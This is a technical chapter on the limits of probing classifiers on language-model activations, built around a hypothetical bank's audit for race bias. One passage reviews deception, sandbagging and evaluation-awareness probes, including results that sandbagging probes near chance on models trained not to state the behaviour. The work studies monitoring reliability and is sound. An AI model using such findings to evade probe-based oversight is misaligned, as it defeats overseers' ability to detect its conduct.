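The untrained network and the control task test different things, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. With the one-hidden-layer probe, accuracy was 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on layer 2 of ELMo, but selectivity was 1.6 points on the untrained network and 8.8 on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied heavily on recognising words, while the probe on layer 2 had to find something more general. On that reading, the similar accuracies don't mean that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

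### Simple probes or powerful ones

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite. If the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the activations hold about a concept, every probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y;h) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and $H_q(Y \mid h)$ is the probe's average error, measured in bits. A probe with a smaller error gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can build, however complicated, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the information.

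Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns whatever label a word had in training, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because knowing a language involves memorising many facts about words. They prefer to compare the activations with a version that keeps the word but removes its context. The choice between the two approaches may matter little in practice. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found them almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

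The main reply is that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. Hewitt and colleagues, like Alain and Bengio, point out that information can be present but unusable, as in an encrypted document. They propose measuring only the information that a chosen family of functions, such as linear ones, can extract. Pimentel and colleagues had already accepted that ease of extraction might be a better goal, but complained that nobody had defined it rigorously.

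*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how few bits Alice needs to send Bob a set of labels when both have the model's activations but only Alice has the labels. In one version of the method, Alice sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both then train identical probes on that batch, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits to send, while one it gave a probability of 0.5 takes a full bit. If the pattern is simple, the probe learns it from the early batches and the total stays small.

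Description length can reveal memorising that accuracy misses. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the random tags looked better encoded, but they took 302 kilobits to send, against 173 for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy ranked the two sets of tags wrongly for eight of the designs, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. On the first layer, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

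Measuring description length would not help the bank much. Sending 2,000 race labels without compression takes 2,000 bits. An ideal memoriser needs one bit the first time each name appears and almost nothing after that, or about 40 bits in total. A probe that detects a general trace of race might use bits on only the first few names. The two would then differ by at most 40 bits out of 2,000, a difference that the probe's ordinary errors could easily hide, so the bank needs more names whichever measure it uses.

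Another weakness of selectivity is that the control score may not depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to get a language model to produce the tags. The method scored 74% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a probe that learned the random tags by itself should be able to do so with any activations. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this objection, since the same linear probe scored between 65% and 76% on the control task, depending on which activations it received.

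In a compliance dispute, the right probe depends on what a party wants to prove. A lawyer who presents the 96% accuracy as evidence that the model represents race should use a simple probe with high selectivity, because the other side could argue that a powerful probe learned to predict race itself. A bank that wants to show that the model doesn't represent race should use the most powerful probe it can build, because a simple one can miss information about race that is there.

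### What high selectivity leaves open

Suppose the bank repeats its test with 4,000 names instead of 40. The race probe still scores 96%, but the control probe now scores 60%, so selectivity is 36 points. Memorising names can no longer explain most of the result, so the probe must be using a feature that the names in each group have in common.

A selective probe, one that scores much better on the real labels than on random ones, may still be detecting something other than race. Random labels break the link between a name and race, but also between the name and its other features. If one group's names are rarer, or the model splits them into more tokens, a probe could use rarity or length and be just as selective. The staff would have to match the two sets of names on such features or test the probe on names where rarity and race aren't correlated.

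Selectivity also provides no evidence about the second claim, that the model uses race. Testing that claim still requires intervening on the activations, such as by removing the information the probe detects (amnesic probing).

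## Testing whether the result survives a change of data

Even if the bank's probe passes these checks, its score applies only to one combination of model, layer and dataset, and changing any of the three can change the score. For example, updating the model alters its activations, and the old probe's weights may no longer fit them.

Hai and Li's results depended heavily on the dataset. Their probes scored nearly perfectly when every text named a demographic group. With the same models and layers, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of the sentences named one and the rest had random labels.

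Most of the fall follows from how AUROC is calculated. It measures how often a probe ranks a random pair of sentences correctly. If 30% of sentences name a group, the chance that neither sentence in a pair does is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The probe can only guess on those pairs, and gets half of them right. Even if it ranked every other pair correctly, it would score 0.51 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755. An auditor who took 1.0 as a sign of severe bias and 0.70 as a sign of moderate bias would be mistaking a difference between datasets for a difference between models.

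Accuracy also depends on the cue a probe is trained to detect. Van Koevering and Field trained two probes, either of which a report could call "the gender probe". The first was trained to tell whether a message was signed with a man's or a woman's name, and its best accuracy was 72%. The second, for writing styles more common among men or women, reached 99%.

### Labels that stand for something else

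The bank wants to know about race, but its labels record only which of 40 names is on each application. A name associated with one race may also suggest a social class or be less familiar. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names in their own audit of language models and found that perceived class varied with perceived race. They therefore treat any difference they find as a response to everything a name conveys, and the bank should treat its probe's score the same way. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a model may link a surname to an institution, such as an elite university.

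Results may differ with other cues for race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit descriptions as cues. According to a summary of that study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways across 14.8 million prompts, and the apparent direction of bias could depend on the cue.

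*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compares probes for explicit mentions of race or ethnicity with probes for indirect cues, such as a language or country. The two kinds of probe picked out partly different neurons (individual units of the network). The neurons for explicit mentions were associated with the names of racial groups, and those for indirect cues with places such as Moscow and Vietnam. The bank's 96% therefore doesn't measure how well a probe could detect race from an applicant's dialect or country of birth.

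Deception probes have a similar problem. The easiest way to collect deceptive answers is to tell a model to lie, or to give it a role in which lying helps. The label then records the instruction or the role, so the probe may learn to detect that instead of deception. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* describes probes trained on contrasting pairs of prompts and on role-play, and tests them on different scenarios, including one about insider trading.

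Even when the label is right, a probe can pick up something related to it. Hai and Li trained gender probes only on sentences with explicitly gendered words, then applied them to sentences about occupations without any. The probes could still tell male-dominated occupations from female-dominated ones, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87 across the six models, so they were detecting occupational stereotypes as well as gender.

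To separate related features, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict in the opposite direction from a probe. They reconstruct a model's activations from a list of features, then leave out one feature at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In their tests, grammar and vocabulary each improved the reconstruction independently, although the two are closely correlated. The bank could do the same with race, the name's rarity, its length in tokens and a rating of the social class it suggests. If leaving out race made no difference, the other features could account for what the race probe had detected. The separation may be harder with only 40 names, especially if nearly all the names from one group suggest the same class.

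### Cues that give the label away

Even when the labels are valid, a probe can score well by detecting something else in the text that always accompanies them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions of each type, using a different benchmark for each. A linear probe told the types apart with 100% accuracy, but it would have scored just as well by recognising the benchmarks. The researchers then subtracted from the activations everything a linear formula could predict from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

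The paper's conclusion that the probe had detected only format is too strong. Each type of reasoning came from its own source, so subtracting the difference between sources also subtracted any difference between types. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the types differently. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was no evidence that the model did, because format and type of reasoning could not be told apart in the data.

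Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova then had another language model rewrite the user requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. It also missed all the evaluation prompts in a set written as conversation.

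Devbunova then trained a new probe on data in which each label included both formats. Its error rate on the rewritten requests was 7.2%, and it classified all the conversational test prompts correctly. However, its test examples came from the same collections as its training examples, so it may partly have been detecting which collection an example came from.

A probe meant to detect misconduct may rely on text that plainly states what the model is doing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, studies probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In such experiments, the instructions may tell the model to behave in this way, or its written reasoning may mention that it is doing so. A probe that relies on those passages detects only what a person could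 find by reading them.

Researchers who evaluate monitors of a model's text normally filter out such passages first, and the ICML study applies the same rule to probes. Removing the passages lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

The study also trained models to show a behaviour without stating it. The table compares the probes' AUROC on these models and in the unfiltered tests.

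| Behaviour | Unfiltered tests | Models that don't state the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging probe scored 0.51, little better than chance. The missing text may not explain the whole difference, because the extra training may also have changed how the models represent the behaviour. Even so, the result weakens the case for using probes as compliance evidence, because these probes performed worst when the model's text gave no sign of the behaviour, which is when an auditor most needs them.

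Testing on another dataset doesn't always reveal that a probe relies on particular words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious requests often score near-perfectly across datasets. But when the researchers removed the most telling words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, meaning that in more than nine in ten pairs of one harmless and one malicious request, the probes rated the harmless one as more malicious. The datasets probably shared these telltale words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also found that such probes learn trigger words and typical phrasing. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes a harder test, in which harmless and malicious prompts contain the same words.

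### New names and a wider margin of error

The bank's staff now train the probe on 30 names and test it on the other 10, five from each group, which gives 500 test applications. Accuracy falls from 96% to 78%. The probe can't have memorised the test names, so the 78% is better evidence that the activations contain something the names in each group share. The fall suggests that part of the original accuracy came from recognising particular names.

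The staff should also hold out some templates (the texts into which they insert the names). Hai and Li compared random splitting with a split that kept all sentences with the same context together, in either training or testing. Random splitting raised AUROC by at most 0.011, but their data paired every context with both groups, so the context could not reveal the label. In applications from real customers, the context might reveal it.

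Uneven pairing can mislead researchers. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In one check with reworded instructions, the ratings seemed to shift against Black applicants by 0.32 points. The researchers then noticed that the two groups had different applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the shift shrank to 0.01.

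How precise is the bank's 78%? The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent cases is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.78$ and $n = 500$, the margin is about 3.6 percentage points. But the 500 applications are not independent, because 50 of them share each name. If the probe misreads a name once, it will probably misread it again. The effective sample size corrects for this:

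$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of applications per name, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's results on two applications with the same name. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the effective sample size is 500 / 25.5, or about 20. The margin grows to about 18 points, so the plausible range is 60% to 96%.

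The staff can estimate the correlation from their own results. The answer changes a great deal with it:

| Correlation within names | Effective sample size | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 10 | 26 |

Even the 18-point margin is slightly too narrow. With only ten names, a statistician would normally use about 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of 21 points.

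Writing more applications under the same ten names would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.5 the effective sample size can never exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20. The staff would need about 255 new names, with 50 applications per name, to bring the margin back to 3.6 points.

Published audits face the same limit. The mortgage study in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) uses 1,500 pairs of applications but only 15 names associated with Black people and 15 associated with White people. Vohra and Ravikiran use 40 pairs of first and last names. Their statistical model allows for an effect of each name, and they repeat the analysis with each name left out in turn. They still warn that 40 pairs limit what they can conclude about individual names.

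The bank can test on all 40 names by training four probes, each leaving out a different ten names for testing. If the combined accuracy were again 78%, the effective sample size would be about 78 and the margin about 9 points. That margin is a little too narrow because the probes share much of their training data. In Hai and Li's tests on pure noise, such combined scores varied 17% to 31% more than the formula for independent data gives.

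Reshuffling the same data and running the whole procedure again adds no new evidence. When Hai and Li treated five reshuffles as independent, their test found a signal in 22% to 37% of datasets that contained none, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

If the bank's model has 40 layers, the staff may train a probe on each and report the best score. Some searching is reasonable. In the two models for which Hai and Li examined every layer, the last layer was never the best on the mixed data, and using the best layer instead raised AUROC by 0.009 to 0.06. But the highest of many noisy scores is usually due partly to luck.

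Suppose no layer held any information that would help with new names. With an effective sample size of 20, each layer's score would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the 40 layers' scores were independent, the best would average about 74%. But neighbouring layers contain similar activations, so their scores rise and fall together and the best would average less than that. If the 40 layers were equivalent to five independent attempts, for example, it would average about 63%. If the staff chose the layer by its score on the ten test names, they should compare their 78% with a figure like these, not with 50%.

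Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in an early draft. They compared the spread of scores among six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as a sign of substantial disparity. But six random numbers tend to spread more widely than two, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even with no disparity.

A separate selection set solves the problem. The staff can divide the 40 names into 20 for training, 10 for selection and 10 for testing. They train a probe on every layer, choose the layer that does best on the selection names, and score that probe once on the test names, so the search does not inflate the test score. They should also use the selection names to choose the type of probe and the cut-off. The selection names must differ from the training names, because new applications under the training names would favour the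 layers where the probe can most easily memorise names.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* selects probes on some kinds of prompts and tests them on others. The Google DeepMind researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on the selection data, and reported its error on the test data. Often another of the 100 would have done much better on the test data, but reporting that one would have overstated how well the probe could be expected to work in use.

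### Other sources and actual use

A probe can pass a test on new names and templates from the bank's own staff and still fail on data from elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones, but the original probe had learned features that did not carry over. Restricting it to between 8 and 15 well-chosen directions in the activations nearly closed the gap, but choosing them required labelled examples from the new datasets.

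The Gemini study found a more severe failure. Its simplest linear probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which averages over all the tokens, missed 13.7% of the short requests and 99.1% of the long ones, in which the request came with a large amount of computer code. A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up about 0.01% of the average, so it hardly affects the score. A developer who tested this probe only on short prompts would not have discovered the problem. Another design, which uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text, missed only 3% of the long requests, even though its training included no long examples.

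For the bank, four tests are the minimum. The staff should fix the probe and its cut-off before they run them.

1. New names, preferably hundreds of them, matched between the groups for rarity and length. The report should give the number of names as well as the number of applications.
2. New templates, with different wording and layout from those in training. Each template should appear with names from both groups.
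3. Another source, such as applications written by an outside team or a different language model. The probe in *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* passed a test of this kind. Some of these applications should indicate race by something other than a name.
4. A sample from actual use. Researchers usually pick names that clearly suggest a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, for example, uses the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Many real applicants have names that suggest no group clearly, so the probe will probably do worse on them. The staff should use the race that applicants report for themselves, which many US mortgage lenders already record for federal reporting, because guessing it from names would bring back the original problem with the labels.

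## What a low score can show

The bank argues that its altered model cannot discriminate by race because a probe can no longer predict race from it. The argument has some merit, because if no classifier of any kind can predict race from the activations behind a decision, the model must approve both groups at the same rate. If classifiers can do only slightly better than chance, the rates can differ only slightly. But one failed probe doesn't establish either condition, and equal approval rates don't rule out every kind of discrimination.

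### From accuracy to approval rates

Suppose that half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and that the model approves a share $p_A$ of group A and a smaller share $p_B$ of group B. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess that every approved applicant belongs to group A and every refused applicant to group B. The guesses are right for the approved members of A and the refused members of B, so their accuracy is

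$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B)$$

With the bank's original approval rates of 60% and 57%, this accuracy is 51.5%. With rates of 60% and 30%, it would be 65%.

The model computes its decision from its activations, so anyone who has the activations could in principle work out the decision and make the same guess. The best possible classifier must therefore do at least as well. If its accuracy is $a$, then

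$$p_A - p_B \le 2a - 1$$

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves this for any yes-or-no decision based on a given set of activations. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) shows that $2a - 1$ is the largest gap such a decision could produce. A lender could produce that gap by approving everyone the best classifier assigns to group A. The bound is therefore the gap under the worst possible decision rule. At 96% accuracy, the bound is 92 points, but the gap in the bank's original model was 3 points.

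If the groups differ in size, $a$ has to be the average of the classifier's accuracy on group A and its accuracy on group B.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connects this reasoning to the four-fifths guideline. Let $\beta$ be the approval rate of the less favoured group. At an impact ratio of 0.80, the other group's rate is $\beta / 0.8 = 1.25\beta$. The gap is $\beta/4$, so predicting the group from the decision has an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \beta/8$. If no classifier can reach that accuracy, any decision that approves at least a share $\beta$ of the less favoured group must have a ratio above 0.80.

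Feldman and colleagues wrote about data on applicants, but the same mathematics applies to a model's activations. They tried the method on three datasets, including the firefighters' exam results from the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. When the method ruled out a ratio below 0.80, the classifiers they tested stayed above 0.80, except in a few cases very close to it.

The method is much less useful when approvals are rare. The table's last column gives the number of independent applications needed for the 95% interval around a probe score of exactly 50% to end at the accuracy in the third column.

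| Approval rate, more favoured group | Approval rate, other group, at a ratio of 0.80 | Accuracy that allows this ratio | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 56% | 270 |
| 30% | 24% | 53% | 1,070 |
| 10% | 8% | 51% | 9,600 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 50.2% | 240,000 |

*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) notes that a decision can have any impact ratio, however low, while predicting the group hardly better than chance. A lender that approves 1% of one group and 0.2% of the other has an impact ratio of 0.20, but its decisions predict the group with only 50.4% accuracy.

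### A score of 52%

Suppose the bank tests its altered model on 500 applications, half from each group and each under a different name, so that the results are independent. The probe scores 52%. If the best classifier's accuracy were also exactly 52%, the approval gap could be at most 4 percentage points.

But the 95% interval around 52% runs from about 47.6% to 56.4%. At 56.4%, the gap in approval rates could be 12.8 points. If the model approved 60% of the more favoured group, it could approve as few as 47.2% of the other, a ratio of 0.79, which is just under four-fifths. With the same score on about 600 applications, the interval would end at 56% and the lowest possible ratio would be about 0.80. If the model approved only 10% of the more favoured group, however, even a score of exactly 52% would not rule out a ratio below 0.80.

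Comparing approval rates on the same 500 applications would give a margin of error of about 9 points on the gap. The probe's margin of 4.4 points on accuracy also becomes about 9 points on the gap, because the bound doubles it. The probe is therefore no more precise than counting decisions, which requires no assumption about the best classifier. The bound is more useful before there are any decisions to count, for instance when a company supplies activations to other firms that will build decision tools on them.

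### Whether another classifier would do better

The 52% calculation assumed that the bank's probe was the best possible classifier, but a probe's score is only a lower bound on the best classifier's score. Researchers have repeatedly found information that an earlier test suggested was gone.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word vectors. One method deletes the part of each vector that lies along a "gender direction" computed from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". The other trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can drop. Both greatly reduce bias as measured along the gender direction.

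Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with either gender before debiasing, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier recovered the original association with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second, compared with over 98% without debiasing. The methods had changed how close "nurse" was to "she", but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

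A different approach, adversarial training, trains a model together with a classifier that is trained to predict the protected attribute, and adjusts the model to make that classifier fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used it on models that predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. During training, the opposing classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggested that the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished model's activations.

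| Attribute and task | New classifier, ordinary training (%) | New classifier, adversarial training (%) | Gap the second score allows (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5 | 56.0 | 12 |
| Race, mentions | 71.5 | 63.1 | 26 |
| Gender, mentions | 60.1 | 58.5 | 17 |
| Age, mentions | 59.4 | 57.3 | 15 |

Adversarial training removed some information, but an auditor who relied on the original classifier's 50% accuracy would have concluded that the model could not treat the groups differently. Using larger opposing classifiers, or up to five at once, sometimes helped but never removed all the information. In general, a probe's low score is weaker evidence once a developer has trained the model against that probe.

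Removing whatever a probe detects can also damage information about things other than the target concept. Null-space projection trains a linear probe for a concept, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that when the concept is correlated with the model's main task, the probe may also use features of the task, even if the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. If race were correlated with income in the bank's data, a race probe might partly detect income. Deleting the probe's direction would then distort information about income and leave some information about race.

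To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so a good removal method should have changed nothing. In one experiment, the task was to find sentences containing number words, and the concept was sentence length. Null-space projection eventually destroyed the classifier's ability to do the task. Stopping earlier, when accuracy first dropped, could make the classifier unfair, because its predicted probabilities now shifted by about 25 points when the length changed.

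They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a probe can be equally accurate on a model that has lost the concept and on one that still uses it. Adversarial training may even favour the model that still uses it.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) presents a method with a mathematical guarantee. It changes the activations as little as possible while making the average vector the same for both groups:

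$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid A] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid B]$$

To do this, it first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and reverses the rescaling.

When two groups of applicants have the same average activations, no linear predictor of group can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The proof covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. A linear predictor does no better on the real activations than it would if each applicant's activations were replaced by their group's average. If the two averages are equal, that replacement gives every applicant the same activations, so the predictor's output is the same for everyone.

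A bank that used LEACE could therefore promise that a linear probe would fail, at least on the data used to fit the method. But that guarantee makes the failure uninformative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55 on average, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

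The guarantee doesn't ensure equal approval rates, even for a linear lending score. Suppose half of group A scores 40 and the other half 80, while everyone in group B scores 60. Both groups average 60, so a logistic regression can't use the score to predict the group. But if the bank approves everyone above 70, it approves half of group A and nobody in group B. The LEACE paper proves that linear predictors satisfy "statistical parity", but it defines this as equal average scores, not equal shares above a cut-off. The bound on approval rates still holds here, because a better classifier could identify group B perfectly by checking whether the score is 60.

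The bank only needs to consider classifiers at least as capable as the part of the model that turns the tested activations into a decision. *LEACE* notes that activations could in theory hold a concept in encrypted form, which no practical classifier could decode, but the model couldn't use information it can't decode either. The bank could copy the layers that follow the tested activations and train the copy to predict race. A score near 50% from that copy would be much better evidence than a linear probe's failure, although the training might still miss something.

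### Information that bypasses the test

The bound also assumes that the whole decision passes through the tested activations. In a transformer, the last token's activations at a middle layer don't meet this condition, because later layers can also use information from earlier tokens, including the applicant's name. If the bank erased race from the last token at layer 20, layer 21 could still recover it from the name.

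The LEACE paper proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer from first to last, refitting the method each time because each erasure changes the later layers. To test the model, the bank could probe all the tokens at one layer together. If the model answers with a single word, the bank could instead probe the last layer at the point where the model produces that word. Neither test covers what happens outside the model, so if a loan officer reads the application and can overrule the model, the bound applies only to the model's recommendation.

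The test data matter just as much. A model that retained no information about applicants' names could still respond to postcodes or schools, so a score of 50% on the bank's invented applications would not rule out a large approval gap among real customers. Results can also differ between test sets from the same source. Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on their original test tweets and 59.7% on a new set.

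### Equal approval rates and unequal errors

Even if the bank met all these conditions, the bound would limit only the difference in approval rates. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. The model approves the members of group A who would repay and the members of group B who would not. It approves 50% of each group, so the decision contains no information about race. If the last layer's activations record only the decision, the best possible classifier scores exactly 50% on them. Yet the model is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B. It also uses race at an earlier layer, so even a score of exactly 50% doesn't rule out disparate treatment.

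This example adapts one that He and colleagues use to show that information can be hidden overall and still appear once the true outcome is known. It also contradicts Elazar and Goldberg's claim, made in an appendix, that hiding the protected attribute guarantees equal error rates when the data are evenly balanced. Their proof shows only that certain sums of rates are equal, and the individual rates can still differ.

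Forcing approval rates to be equal can even cause errors. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if two groups have equal approval rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true repayment rates. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other would repay, and a model approved both groups equally often, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 10 percentage points.

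Experiments show that such differences can survive erasure. The LEACE paper removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies and then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. In the original model, the rate at which the classifier recognised people's professions typically differed by 0.198 between men and women. The difference fell to 0.084 after erasure but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered activations.

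He and colleagues found a more serious problem in hospital X-rays. They wanted to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After they used LEACE to erase information about the tube, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Treated cases had been easier to detect than untreated ones, but they became harder. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

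They recommend testing nonlinear classifiers separately for each true outcome. The bank would need one race probe for applicants who would repay and another for those who would not. But it knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved.

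## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because a probe can miss information that the model uses or detect information that it doesn't use. Testing whether the model uses race therefore requires intervening on its activations.

### Models encode things they don't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small neural networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences. Tense never varied in this data, so it could not help a network find the right answer. They then trained probes to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. For one network design, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.9%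 accurate when the network had been trained on an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs. The results were nearly as close for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%).

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. In networks trained on the full dataset, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Networks that started from random vectors still kept some information that their task didn't require. Probes beat the 50% baseline by a similar margin whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

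In an artificial test, networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, yet probes detected it with accuracy well above chance. Their accuracy was lower in smaller networks, perhaps because those had less capacity for irrelevant information.

The bank's far larger model could likewise encode race while judging mortgages on income alone.

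### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property for a task by removing the property from its activations. They reasoned that if the model uses the property, removing it should make the model worse at the task.

1. Remove the property by iterative null-space projection, deleting the direction of one linear probe after another until a new probe does no better than the majority-class baseline, give or take a point.
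2. Let the model finish its work from the altered activations, and measure how much its output changes.
3. Start again from the original activations, delete the same number of random directions, and compare.

If $w$ is a probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, deleting its direction changes the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

If the activations are 2 and 1 and the probe's weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 times each weight from the matching activation gives new activations of 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Their weighted sum is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same procedure gives 0 for any starting activations, so the probe now gives every input the same score.

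Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model predicted the right word. BERT could see the word, so its accuracy started at about 94%.

| Property | Baseline (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
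| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine part-of-speech information, which sorts words into 45 categories, cut word prediction accuracy by 82 points, to 12.3%. But removing 585 random directions also cut it by 38 points. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing that many directions does a lot of damage whatever they encode.

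Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, since only one of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant. The phrase results are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a model's output need not depend on a property that a probe can read.

Even these results apply only to what happens after the point of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing the boundaries from some of its middle layers had a small effect. If the bank removes race at layer 30 and the decisions stay the same, it can't conclude that the model ignores race, because the model may already have used race to lower its estimate of creditworthiness at layer 15.

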